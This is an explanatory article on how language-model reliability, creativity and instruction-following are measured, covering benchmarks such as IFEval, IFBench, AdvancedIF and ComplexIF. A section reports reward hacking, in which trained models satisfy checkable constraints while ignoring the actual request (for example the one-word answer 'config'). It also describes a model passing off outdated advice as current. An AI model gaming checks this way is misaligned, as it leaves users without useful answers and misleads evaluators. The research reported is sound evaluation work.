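# How reliability, creativity and instruction-following are measured in language models

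## The three claims and the words needed to test them

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Companies that build these models replace them often, and they often announce the new model as more reliable, more creative and better at following instructions. Checking these claims requires testing, and testers have borrowed much of their vocabulary from schools and psychology.

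The best-known wording of the three claims dates from 14 March 2023, when OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, released the model GPT-4 and described it as "more reliable, creative, and able to handle much more nuanced instructions" than its predecessor, GPT-3.5. OpenAI added that the difference "can be subtle" in casual conversation and comes out when "the complexity of the task reaches a sufficient threshold". Fortune (2023) printed the claim with this qualification the same day. A day later, Crouse (2023) remarked in *OpenAI debuts GPT-4 after year of training on Azure supercomputer* that the exact difference between the generations can be hard to measure.

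The condition makes the claim more specific, because it predicts little or no difference on easy tasks, but it also makes the claim harder to refute. OpenAI's post gives no unit of complexity and no threshold, so anyone who finds no difference may be told that the tasks were too simple. A tester can avoid this problem by choosing a scale of complexity beforehand, such as the number of requirements in a request, and checking whether the gap between the models widens as complexity increases.

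"More reliable" is also only a comparison. In the same post, OpenAI warned that GPT-4 "still is not fully reliable" because it invented facts and made reasoning errors.

### Qualities that nobody can observe directly

Researchers cannot measure a model's creativity directly, as they can a person's height. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) makes this comparison and uses the social-science term "construct" for a theoretical quantity that has to be inferred from things researchers can observe. Reliability and instruction-following are constructs too. They look more solid, probably because single failures are easy to spot, but a model's tendency to fail still has to be inferred.

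Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, describe the route from a word to a number as a series of levels. The first is the background concept, which includes everything people may mean by the word. Researchers narrow this to an explicit definition. They then build instruments to fit the definition, such as scoring rules or guidelines for human markers, and apply them to get measurements. Keeping these levels separate helps identify what people disagree about. When one reviewer calls a model reliable and another calls it unreliable, they may disagree about the definition, which people can debate without knowing any engineering, or they may share a definition but disagree about whether the instrument matches it.

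For the words in OpenAI's sentence, these definitions will do to begin with:

- Reliability is how dependably a model gives correct or acceptable results, across repeated runs, rewordings and faults, and with confidence that matches its success.
- Creativity is the production of output that is both new and fitting or valuable for the task.
- Instruction-following is the production of output that meets the requirements a user or developer has stated or clearly implied.

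Other people define these terms differently, and many of the qualities that researchers test have no agreed definition. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a way of scoring the results. About 78% of the benchmark articles defined the quality to be measured, and the reviewers judged nearly half of those definitions to be contested.

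### What comes out of a model

OpenAI first trained GPT-4, like its earlier GPT models, to predict the next word in a document. Given some text, such a model assigns a probability to every possible next piece, which may be a word or part of one. The software then draws one piece, adds it to the text and repeats the process. This drawing is called sampling, and a setting called temperature controls how random it is. Suppose only two words are possible, and at temperature 1 the model gives "lamp" a probability of 80% and "light" 20%. The probability of "lamp" rises to 94% at temperature 0.5 and falls to 67% at temperature 2.

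The same request can return different text even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the most likely piece. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government evaluators, lists the way providers process requests in batches as one cause. A single response is therefore one of many that the model could have produced, and a tester who looks at only one learns little.

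OpenAI wrote that after the first stage of training, a model may respond to a question in ways far from what the user intended, and that it takes careful prompting to get it to answer questions at all. Developers therefore add a second stage, post-training, to make the model follow instructions and behave as they want. For GPT-4, this stage used reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of responses steer the model. Post-training does not affect all scores alike. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) credits it with better results on measures of factuality, but OpenAI found that it did not improve exam performance and, without active effort, lowered it. A score therefore applies to a particular version of a model, with particular post-training and settings, and loses much of its meaning if the tester doesn't record them.

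### Items, scoring rules and graders

A tester who wants to put a number on one of the three qualities has to choose tasks, a scoring rule and a grader.

A test item is a single question or problem in a test. Any set of items is a small sample of the possible tasks, and a sample chosen for convenience can mislead. Bean and colleagues give the example of benchmarks that reuse questions from AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without calculators. Its setters choose numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a good result does not predict how well a model will handle large numbers.

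The scoring rule turns a response into a number. The most common rule is exact match, which gives credit only if the response matches the stored answer; 81% of the benchmarks in the review used it at least in part. An essay or a story has no stored answer to match, so testers may use a rubric, a list of separate criteria that a grader uses to mark the response.

The grader is whatever assigns the score. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by the developer of the Claude models, distinguishes three kinds:

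| Grader | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| A program | Fast, cheap, gives the same result each time | Rejects valid answers in an unexpected form; poor with nuance |
| A person | The standard for checking the other graders | Slow and expensive |
| Another language model (a model judge) | Copes with free text and open-ended tasks | Marks vary between runs; needs checking against people |

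Of the benchmarks from 2018 to 2024 that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 17% used a model judge for at least some of the scoring and 13% used human ratings. Model judges have since become common. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says that automatic grading is increasingly central to comparing models, and that a language model often does the grading. It also warns that automation puts testers under pressure to measure what a machine can easily score instead of what they wanted to know. This probably affects creativity most, since a program can count words much more easily than it can tell whether a story is good.

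### One response, several scores

Suppose the owner of a bicycle shop asks a model for a catalogue story about a lamp. The story may have at most 50 words and must not contain the word "new". The owner adds that the lamp runs for 30 hours on one charge. Here is an invented response:

> Ruth knew the coast road by its potholes. The night the power failed across the village, she rode it anyway, with a lamp on the handlebars and medicine in the basket. The lamp could run for forty hours on one charge, and she needed two hours. By morning, three neighbours had asked where she bought the lamp.

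A program can check some parts of instruction-following. It can count the story's 48 words and confirm that they are within the limit. A search for the forbidden word "new" as a whole word passes the story, while a cruder search for the letters n-e-w in sequence fails it because it contains "knew". The shop owner would surely prefer the first search. Neither search can show whether the story suits a catalogue, so the tester needs a person or a model judge for that requirement.

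The story gives the figure as forty hours, but the owner said thirty, so a grader who compares the story with the request will mark a factual error. Because the owner supplied the figure, the mistake could also be classed as a failure to follow instructions. The tester has to choose one category to avoid counting it twice. This one error does not establish how dependable the model is. To measure that, the tester sends the request, for example, twenty times and counts the responses with the right figure. If 17 have it, the model's success rate on this item is 85%, but with so few runs the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 64% to 95%.

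A reader judging creativity might like the potholes and the medicine and give the story a good mark. The tester then compares all twenty responses and finds that in fourteen of them a woman goes out on a bicycle during a power cut. Ruth's story is no worse, but it no longer seems very original. The story could fairly get a good mark on its own while the whole set gets a low mark for variety.

The tester has used the same twenty runs for two purposes, wanting the same figure every time for one and a different plot every time for the other. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) allow for a similar difference in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They study agents, models that carry out tasks by using tools, and among other things they measure whether an agent takes similar steps each time. They accept that similar steps may be less desirable in open-ended creative work, and suggest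 that users can then leave this measure out of the consistency score.

OpenAI's launch material contains a real case of overlap. Its product page (OpenAI, 2023) illustrated the claim that GPT-4 was "more creative and collaborative than ever before" with a request to explain the plot of *Cinderella* in one sentence. Each word had to begin with the next letter of the alphabet, from A to Z, "without repeating any letters". *OpenAI announces GPT4*, a mailing-list post, reproduces the answer, which begins "A beautiful Cinderella, dwelling eagerly, finally gains happiness" and ends with "xenial youth zealously".

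The sentence would pass an automated check, because it has 26 words whose initials run from A to Z. (The ban on repeated letters can only apply to the initials, since 26 ordinary words would have to use some letter twice.) But it explains the plot thinly. It includes a prince, a slipper and some jealous kin but leaves out the ball and midnight, and someone who had never heard the tale could hardly work it out from this. So the example that OpenAI filed under creativity mostly tests instruction-following. It is also a single output, so it doesn't show how often the model would succeed.

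### Two meanings of reliability

In educational testing, reliability is a property of test scores. The *Assessment Glossary* of the US National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) defines it as the degree to which scores are consistent over repeated applications of a measurement procedure. In engineering, reliability is a property of the system being tested. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026), it concerns whether a system dependably performs its intended function over a stated period and under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues divide this engineering sense into consistent behaviour, robustness to changed conditions, predictable failure and limits on the harm that failures cause. According to both works, average accuracy does not capture reliability in this sense.

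The two meanings are very different. For example, two models might each average 50% on a benchmark of 100 items. Model A always solves the same 50 items and fails the rest, while Model B has a 50% chance of solving each item on every attempt. Their accuracy is equal, but only Model A's users can learn which jobs to give it.

If the tester repeats the test, A scores exactly 50 again, but B's score varies with a standard deviation of 5 points, so 45 one day and 55 the next would not be unusual. Running every item twenty times and averaging the results reduces that standard deviation to about 1.1 points. This makes the measurement much steadier but leaves B as erratic as before. A measurement can also vary when the thing measured hasn't changed, as when a model judge gives the same story six points on Monday and eight on Tuesday. It is safest to use "reliability" for the model and "test reliability"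 for the measurement.

### Whether the score reflects the quality

A score can be consistent without being valid. Validity is the degree to which a score reflects the quality it is named after. For example, a program that counts exclamation marks will always give the same story the same number, but that number is not a valid measure of creativity.

Validity depends on what someone wants to conclude. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) consider a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. One person concludes from this that the system can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, and another that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert. The second conclusion goes much further beyond the evidence, and Salaudeen and colleagues hold that the further a conclusion goes, the stronger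 its justification has to be. Similarly, if a model keeps to a word limit, that is decent evidence that it will keep to other word limits, but far weaker evidence that it will follow "much more nuanced instructions".

A test can also measure something its designers did not intend. Bean and colleagues found that 21% of the benchmarks they reviewed required answers in a specific format, which can itself be hard for a model. A model that solves a mathematics problem but formats the answer wrongly may lose the point, so its mathematics score partly measures instruction-following. One way to check for this problem is to compare scores across tests. Scores on two creativity tests should correlate more closely with each other than with scores on a test of something else. If they do not, at least one of the two tests is mislabelled.

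Such checks are not routine. Of the reviewed articles, 53% offered any evidence that their benchmark was valid, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. In January 2026, the American standards agency NIST wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluation "are only beginning to emerge".

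## Instructions that a program can check

A word limit is a verifiable instruction, meaning one that a short program can check. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a benchmark built from such instructions. The team, mostly at Google, wanted to avoid using human graders and model judges. This meant leaving out requests like "write with a funny tone", because nobody can say exactly when a response has complied.

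### How IFEval works

IFEval has 25 types of instruction. Several concern vocabulary, such as using a given word a certain number of times or not at all. Others set the length in words, sentences or paragraphs, or prescribe a format, such as an exact number of bullet points. Some are odder, such as writing without commas or entirely in capitals. Each type has a checking program and blanks for numbers or words, so "at least 400 words" and "at most 150 words" belong to the same type.

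The benchmark contains 541 prompts (requests given to a model), each a basic task with one to three instructions attached. Combining instructions at random can produce impossible prompts, such as one that demands five paragraphs in fewer than 20 words. And if every prompt used the same wording, a model might do well only because it had learned that wording. Zhou and colleagues therefore used a language model to remove illogical combinations and reword the rest, then checked and edited every prompt by hand.

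One of the prompts asks for a rap that tells professionals how to get babies to sleep through the night. It has three further requirements, and a simple search is enough to check each of them:

- The rap must have a title in double angle brackets. The program looks for a pair of these brackets with text between them.
- At least two passages must have asterisks around them as highlighting. The program counts such passages.
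- The response must end with a postscript that starts with "P.P.S". The program looks for that marker.

A response with a bracketed title, two highlighted words and "P.P.S. Good night" would pass all three checks. No program checks whether the response is a rap or mentions babies.

### Four scores from the same responses

IFEval reports two scores. Per-instruction accuracy is the percentage of all instructions that the model followed, and per-prompt accuracy is the percentage of prompts in which it followed every instruction. If a model writes the rap with its title and highlights but omits the postscript, it has followed two of the three instructions but failed the prompt.

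The share of instructions a model meets can be much higher than the share of responses that meet every instruction. If a model meets each of three instructions 90% of the time, and its failures are independent, it meets all three in about 73% of cases (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). With ten instructions, the figure drops to 35%. If the failures on three instructions always occurred in the same responses, the model would meet all three 90% of the time, and if they never occurred together, only 70% of the time.

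Most IFEval prompts contain too few instructions to produce a gap that large. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (Purpura, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 1.54 instructions per prompt. GPT-4 followed 83.6% of the instructions and fully satisfied 76.9% of the prompts. A rough calculation that treats failures as independent predicts 76% (0.836 to the power of 1.54), so GPT-4's failures seem to have been roughly independent.

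The other distinction is between strict and loose scoring. Under strict scoring, the program checks the response exactly as the model wrote it, which can be unfair. If the user wants an email to end with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that sentence in bold, the asterisks that mark the bold type can make an exact search fail. An opening line like "Sure, here it is:" can also make a response fail, even if the rest does what the user wanted.

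Loose scoring allows for these things. The program checks eight versions of the response: the original and copies with the asterisks, the first line or the last line removed, in every combination. The model gets credit if any version passes, so a loose score can't be lower than the strict one. But loose scoring can also give credit wrongly, since a response that exceeds its word limit may pass once its first line is removed. For this reason, Zhou and colleagues use it as a supplement to strict scoring.

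They published these results for GPT-4 and for PaLM 2 S, a smaller Google model:

| Model and scoring | Instructions followed | Prompts fully satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, strict | 83.6% | 76.9% |
| GPT-4, loose | 85.4% | 79.3% |
| PaLM 2 S, strict | 55.8% | 43.1% |
| PaLM 2 S, loose | 59.1% | 47.0% |

GPT-4's "IFEval score" could thus be between 77% and 85%, depending on which of the four scores is reported. Some researchers average all four, as *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) does, which would give GPT-4 81%. If a publication only says "IFEval", readers could easily make the mistake of comparing one model's per-prompt strict score with another's average.

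### Why high scores stopped being informative

By 2025 many leading models scored above 80%, and so did some very small ones with two billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, call the benchmark saturated, meaning that scores have bunched near the top. Small differences between scores are therefore weak evidence that one model is better. For a model that satisfies 90% of 541 prompts, the 95% confidence interval extends about 2.5 points in each direction.

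A worse problem, which more prompts wouldn't fix, is that IFEval's 25 types of instruction are public, so developers can train models on them. Pyatkin and colleagues point to the technical report on Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B, which describes training data that combine artificial requests with IFEval's types of instruction. A high score may therefore show only that a model was trained on these types.

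Pyatkin and colleagues, most of them at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), responded with IFBench, which has 58 new types of constraint, meaning a requirement on the output. Some came from users outside the team, who described constraints they had tried on models. The researchers wrote others to cover basic skills such as counting and copying. They attached the constraints to 300 requests from unreleased conversations in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Human annotators then checked that each constraint made sense with its request.

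Many of the constraints are hard. One requires two statements for every question, another requires ten palindromes of at least five letters, and a third allows only words whose length is a prime number. A fourth requires each word to start with the next letter of the alphabet, which is nearly the task OpenAI gave GPT-4 with *Cinderella*.

Leading models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50%. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models overfit to IFEval, meaning that they have learned its particular constraints rather than a general ability to follow constraints. The drop alone is weak evidence for this, because the researchers deliberately chose difficult constraints. A model that had never trained on either benchmark would probably also do worse on constraints involving palindromes than on those involving commas.

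One of their training experiments separates the two explanations better. They trained versions of the same model on IFEval's types of constraint but with different ranges of numbers. For example, one version was trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and tested on limits of 1 to 20. It consistently scored lower than a version trained on the same range as the test. A limit of 15 sentences is no more unusual than a limit of 25, so the model must have learned something narrower than how to keep to a limit. The experiment used only one openly available model, though, and doesn't show how much of the drop in commercial models comes from overfitting.

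IFBench scores have since risen considerably. In May 2026, Ai2 (2026) reported a top score of 82.9% but argued that the benchmark had still not saturated, because some new models did poorly on it and its ranking of models differed from rankings of general capability. On *IFBench Benchmark*, a leaderboard run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, the top three models score 83.3%, 82.9% and 82.9%, a gap of about one prompt out of 300.

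Researchers can generate new constraints automatically instead of writing them by hand when the old ones stop being useful. *COLLIE* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which came out a few months before IFEval, introduced a small grammar for this purpose. Its basic parts are counts ("exactly ten words") and positions ("the third word is 'soft'"). These can apply to letters, words, sentences or paragraphs, and the researcher joins them with "and" or "or". Software then searches real text, such as Wikipedia articles and old books, for passages that fit the pattern and takes the constraint's numbers and words from them, so every task has at least one natural solution.

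The resulting dataset has 13 patterns and 2,080 tasks. In July 2023, GPT-4 succeeded on 50.9% of the tasks on average. It always succeeded when a sentence had to start with a given word, but only 40% to 60% of the time when the word had to come last. This is probably because the model writes from left to right, so to end on a particular word it has to shape the whole sentence to fit.

### What happens when the checks become the reward

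Programs that check responses can also be used to train a model. Pyatkin and colleagues had a model write 16 responses to each prompt, scored them with the programs, and used the scores as rewards, so that training made successful responses more likely. For training, they combined IFEval's 25 types of instruction with 29 new ones that do not appear in IFBench.

Starting from a version of Tülu 3 8B, an open model by Ai2, this training raised the IFEval score from 81.1% to 92.2% and the IFBench score from 25.5% to 44.6%. The second increase is more interesting because the model had not seen IFBench's constraints in training, so what it learned from program-checked constraints carried over to new ones, at least to some extent. Training with up to five or six constraints per prompt worked better than training with fewer, even though IFBench prompts have no more than two.

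But the model's score on AlpacaEval 2, in which a model judge compares responses for general quality, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. Pyatkin and colleagues give an extreme example of this over-training. The prompt asks how far a flower shop should cut its prices to earn the most, and adds requirements about length, keywords and highlighting. The response only repeats the required keywords in bold, without attempting the mathematics. When the researchers added a reward for general quality, the AlpacaEval 2 score recovered to 31.6, but the IFBench score was only 30%.

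In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) looked for the same problem in current leading models. They ran the models on IFBench and had three model judges rate, from 1 to 10, how well each response answered the request itself. Models that satisfied more constraints tended to get lower ratings. For example, DeepSeek V4 Pro had to answer a question and include exactly five numbers. Its reply, "No. 0 1 2 3 4", got full credit from the program and a 2 from the judges. Its answer to the same question without the constraint got a 9.3.

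In training experiments on five small-model set-ups, rewards from programs that check constraints raised the average constraint score from 27.0% to 44.9% but lowered the average quality rating from 4.5 to 3.0. One of the trained models, asked to explain a piece of computer code without repeating any word more than five times, answered only "config".

The judges were told to reward depth, so a brief answer could lose marks even when a constraint made brevity sensible. That can't explain the rating for "config", since the constraint left plenty of room for an explanation, and the untrained model gave a decent one that also passed. The loss of quality is avoidable. Yoon and colleagues added a bonus for responses that the original model was reasonably likely to give to the request without the constraint, which raised the constraint score to 34.6% while quality stayed at 4.6.

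These cases matter for validity because a model can score high on IFEval or IFBench while ignoring the main thing the user wanted. When a user asks for an explanation in few words, the request covers both content and length, and these benchmarks mostly check the length.

### What an average hides

Purpura and colleagues at the bank Capital One published a benchmark in January 2026 that reports results separately for each of 21 constraints. Its 4,000 prompts ask for business texts, such as a marketing email for wireless earbuds, and each has 1 to 20 constraints. Most of the constraints are ones a company might want, including short paragraphs, a given tone, and no unsupported claims.

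Across the seven models they tested, compliance with one constraint, to arrange the text in lists using only dashes, ran from 0.07 for DeepSeek-R1 8B to 0.99 for Llama 3.3 70B. Yet if one averages all 21 constraints for each model, the results lie between 0.86 and 0.93. Two models with the same average can also have quite different strengths:

| Constraint | Llama 3.3 70B | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
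| Arrange the text in lists with dashes | 0.99 | 0.66 |
| Keep to a given level of readability | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| Avoid certain keywords | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Support every claim | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Average of all 21 constraints | 0.93 | 0.93 |

Of these two models, Llama is the better choice for a company whose software requires dashes, and Claude for a company with a list of forbidden words, but the average score doesn't help either company choose.

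The program that checks for lists passes a response if at least half its lines begin with a dash, so a good list that uses another symbol fails. A program can't judge tone or contradictions, so Purpura and colleagues had a model mark these out of ten. A response needed only a 5, labelled "neutral" in the marking scheme, to pass. All seven models scored at least 0.99 on avoiding contradictions, perhaps partly because the pass mark was so low. Such near-perfect scores also raise every model's average and make the models look more alike.

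### Contrived rules and impartial graders

Some instructions that a program can check have little practical use, such as writing a recipe in which every word has a prime length. Purpura and colleagues object that IFEval's constraints are easy to measure but often irrelevant to real use, and give the example of requiring a certain number of words in capitals. Pyatkin and colleagues concede that their own constraints may "seem unnatural or contrived", because many things that users ask for have no simple check. *DIAL* (2026) opens with the example of a user who says "Keep it short" without saying how short. A tester could write a program that allows 50 words, but would have to make up that limit.

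Ai2 replies that IFBench's requests come from real conversations. They do, but the researchers later added the constraints that the programs check.

One advantage of strange constraints, such as requiring ten palindromes in an email, is that a model is unlikely to satisfy them by accident, so a tester doesn't need to check what it writes without the instruction. By contrast, all seven models in the Capital One study scored above 0.99 on keeping sentences under about 25 words, but they might have written short sentences anyway. A tester would have to run the same prompts without that instruction to find out.

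The main argument for checkable constraints is that they need no subjective grader. Anyone who doubts a program's result can read the code and reproduce the result by running it again. Programs make mistakes, as the bold postscript shows, but other people can find and correct them. This makes tests more reliable, and it may be all a tester needs for a narrow claim, such as that a model keeps to word limits. But these programs don't check the rest of the response. Yoon and colleagues had to go back to model judges to learn whether the models in their study had also answered the question.

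## Subtle, conflicting and unstated instructions

OpenAI's claim for GPT-4 concerned "much more nuanced instructions", and a ban on commas is hardly nuanced. An instruction can be subtle for several reasons. Suppose the owner of the bicycle shop sets up a chatbot for customers:

- The instruction concerns tone or meaning. The owner wants answers that sound friendly but not pushy.
- It depends on a condition. If a customer mentions a crash, the chatbot should give the workshop's phone number before anything else.
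- It came many messages earlier. A customer asked at the start for prices in euros and, ten messages later, wants to know what a helmet costs.
- It conflicts with another instruction. The owner allows only questions about bicycles, and a customer asks for a soup recipe.
- Nobody stated it. A customer who has mentioned a bad knee asks for a day's ride and would surely prefer a flat one.

Most of these are beyond a checking program, so researchers test them with rubrics.

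### From a rubric to a score

A rubric splits a request into atomic criteria, each a yes-or-no question about a single requirement. A grader, usually a model judge, answers every question for each response. The tester combines the answers into one score.

*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Meta, includes a rubric for a request about hikes in the Ozarks, a highland region of the United States. Its seven criteria require the response to recommend five to eight hikes there, put each trail's name in a bold, italic and underlined header, follow the header with one to three short paragraphs, order the hikes from shortest to longest, end each section with the time needed, write times as "Xhrs Xmins", and replace two trails from the previous version. The graded response meets six of the seven criteria because its headers are bold but not italic or underlined.

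The two common ways of combining the answers match IFEval's per-prompt and per-instruction accuracy. This response fails under the all-or-nothing rule and scores 86% by the share of criteria met. A careless response that met only two criteria would score 29% by share, but would get the same failing result as this one under the all-or-nothing rule.

On a single request, the rules can't put two responses in opposite orders, because a response that meets every criterion wins under both. Over several requests they can. Here are invented results for two models on two requests with seven criteria each:

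| | First request | Second request | Requests fully met | Share of criteria met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 7 of 7 | 3 of 7 | 50% | 71% |
| Model B | 6 of 7 | 6 of 7 | 0% | 86% |

If the shop's software automatically publishes responses that follow every rule and rejects the rest, Model A is more useful, because half its responses are published. Someone who edits everything before publication would probably prefer Model B's near misses.

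The share rule also counts all failures equally. A perfectly formatted list of eight hikes in Colorado would meet six of the seven criteria, as many as the list with the plain headers. In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026) warn that partial credit can go to confidently wrong answers, and that taking "atomic" too literally makes a rubric worse. They recommend that each criterion cover the smallest unit that still means something. If the hiking rubric split its header criterion into bold, italic and underlined, three of nine points would depend on header formatting.

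Some tasks cannot be split into separate constraints. Xue, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *CCR-Bench* that most benchmarks make tasks harder by adding separate constraints, whereas real work has branching procedures, unstated steps and formats that are part of the content. Some of their 174 tasks involve a procedure, such as booking a flight, in which the model has to work out for itself when a sub-procedure begins. If it takes a wrong branch early on, doing the later steps well helps little, and the share of criteria met would overstate its success.

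### Two benchmarks written by experts

AdvancedIF has 1,645 prompts, and people wrote both the prompts and the rubrics. Its 402 single requests contain at least six instructions each. Another 736 items are conversations in which earlier instructions still apply, and 507 test whether a model obeys a system prompt, a developer's standing instructions for how to behave with every user. Scoring is all-or-nothing. GPT-5 did best, with 86.9% on the single requests, 73.9% on the conversations and 72.8% on the system prompts. These figures don't show how often ordinary users encounter failures, because the writers kept only prompts on which a model had already failed.

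Mehta and colleagues, at the data company Surge AI, released ComplexConstraints in June 2026. It has 75 prompts and 1,559 criteria, about 21 per prompt. The prompts imitate professional work such as scheduling and editing documents, and some constraints depend on one another, apply only under certain conditions or are unstated. Before a criterion is used, its author checks that the model judge gives the right verdict on a reference response. The author then edits the response so that the right verdict changes, and checks again. One criterion, that a poem should avoid alliteration, had to be reworded because the judge counted "his heart" as alliteration.

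On 3 June 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro met every criterion on 40.4% of the prompts, GPT-5.5 on 38.7% and GPT-5.4 on 4.9%. All-or-nothing scoring with so many criteria magnifies differences between models. If failures were independent, GPT-5.5 would have met each criterion about 95.5% of the time and GPT-5.4 about 86.5%, so a gap of 9 points per criterion would become a gap of 34 points per prompt.

With 75 prompts, a score near 40% has a 95% confidence interval of about 11 points in each direction. The top seven models all scored between 33.6% and 40.4%, so we can't tell from the leaderboard which of them is best. Agreement between the two benchmarks wouldn't be fully independent evidence either, because Meta hired Surge to supply AdvancedIF's prompts and rubrics.

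### Demands from earlier messages

Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), in *MultiChallenge*, assembled 273 conversations of up to ten turns, each ending with a request from the user. The benchmark, from the company Scale AI, covers four demands that earlier messages can place on the final response:

- Instruction retention means keeping to a rule from the user's first message. Someone planning a children's film festival rules out films with UK age ratings of 15 or 18, and later asks for historical films.
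- Inference memory means using a fact without a reminder. A user looking for a restaurant mentions a girlfriend's nut allergy, and later asks for dessert recipes for her.
- Reliable versioned editing means finding the right earlier draft. A user changes a schedule several times and then refers to the plan as it stood before one of the changes.
- Self-coherence means not abandoning earlier advice just to agree with the user. The model has explained that an e-reader needs registering after it connects to wifi. The user then asks whether choosing a book is all that's left.

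The e-reader case tests whether the model sticks to what it said. This seems closer to reliability than to instruction-following, since the user gives no instruction that the model could break.

Each conversation comes with one yes-or-no question, such as whether any of the suggested desserts contains nuts. A grader can answer it from the final response alone.

The best of six leading models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, passed 41.4% of the conversations. The scores are low partly because Sirdeshmukh and colleagues kept a conversation only if at least three of these six models failed it. The benchmark also can't show that models forget, because that requires comparing how they do when the same kind of instruction comes early in a conversation and when it comes late.

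### ComplexIF, with programs on one side and rubrics on the other

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *ComplexIF*, using a benchmark they released in November. They took requests from existing datasets, removed the constraints, and had models write conversations about the remaining topics, with new constraints spread across the messages. The model under test writes only the last response, which has to satisfy all the constraints.

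ComplexIF has two splits. The program-checked split has 1,245 tasks with four to ten user messages and one to three constraints from IFBench. The rubric split has 1,471 tasks and 10,003 criteria, which Xu and colleagues modelled on AdvancedIF. Programs could check about a fifth of these criteria, and three model judges graded the rest. To make sure that every task was possible, the researchers kept only those where a strong model satisfied all the constraints at least once in eight attempts.

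They tested 14 models. The table shows the percentage of tasks on which each model satisfied every constraint, with rubric scores averaged over the three judges:

| Model | Program-checked split | Rubric split |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.4 | 72.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36.2 | 70.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.5 | 76.5 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 28.8 | 64.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 27.5 | 65.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.2 | 71.5 |
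| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.6 | 69.7 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 23.5 | 61.8 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 22.2 | 63.7 |
| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | 20.1 | 61.8 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 18.2 | 60.1 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 15.8 | 56.8 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 14.8 | 53.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 11.9 | 55.4 |

On average, the models met 90.6% of the individual rubric criteria but only 37.5% of the program-checked constraints. IFBench's constraints are awkward by design, while many rubric criteria describe what a decent response would do anyway, such as not insulting the client's competitors. The gap therefore doesn't show that the models handle subtle instructions better than simple ones.

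Two features of the set-up affect the ranking. Claude Opus 4.6 leads the rubric split, but the researchers kept a task in that split only if Claude Opus 4.6 solved it at least once in eight attempts. The commercial models also ran with "thinking" on, so they wrote out reasoning before answering, while most of the open models ran with it off. When Xu and colleagues turned thinking on for Qwen3.5 27B, its program-checked score rose from 22.3% to 37.6%, higher than Claude Opus 4.6's.

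Every model's pass rate fell as constraints were added. The average on the program-checked split was 33.4% with one constraint, 20.5% with two and 12.5% with three. The share of individual constraints met hardly changed, so pass rates fell because the models had more constraints to meet, not because each constraint became harder.

Longer conversations made no detectable difference, and models followed constraints from the opening message about as often as recent ones. This is fairly good evidence that forgetting isn't the main problem in conversations of up to ten user messages. But Xu and colleagues note that accuracy on another benchmark, SEQUOR, fell over conversations of 50 turns.

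They also had the three judges grade the same responses to measure how much rubric scores depend on the judge. The 14 models passed an average of 68.1% of the tasks with Claude Opus 4.6 as judge and 61.2% with GPT-5.5. That 6.9-point gap is larger than the 1.8-point gap between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6. But the judges ranked the models almost identically, with correlations of at least 0.97. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend using programs to check format constraints and model judges to check semantic ones, and advise readers to compare rubric scores only when they come from the same judge.

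Two of their cases show what each kind of grader catches. In one, a user wanted a poem in which the last word of every sentence is also the first word of the next. Claude Opus 4.6 ended one sentence with "sea" and began the next with "Sea-light", so the program failed it. In the other, the system prompt for a social media assistant said that its knowledge of trends stopped in early 2023 and that it should admit this when asked about later ones. When a user asked what was popular in June 2024, Gemini 3.1 Pro kept the required playful tone but presented its advice as up to date. A simple program would not have detected this error.

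### When two people want different things

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) gives the example of HaikuBot, a chatbot whose developer has told it to answer every message with a single haiku. A user asks for three romantic haiku to choose from. The test checks whether models follow OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. The Model Spec ranks a developer's instructions above a user's, so a single haiku passes and three haiku fail. A grader who had read only the user's message would pass the three haiku and fail the single one.

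*IH-Benchmark* (2026) separates instruction-following from the question of which instruction prevails when sources of different priority give conflicting ones. Someone has to choose the order of priority, which researchers call an instruction hierarchy. According to *Position, Role or Label?* (2026), the order for OpenAI's gpt-oss models is system messages first, then messages from the developer, the user, the model itself and its tools.

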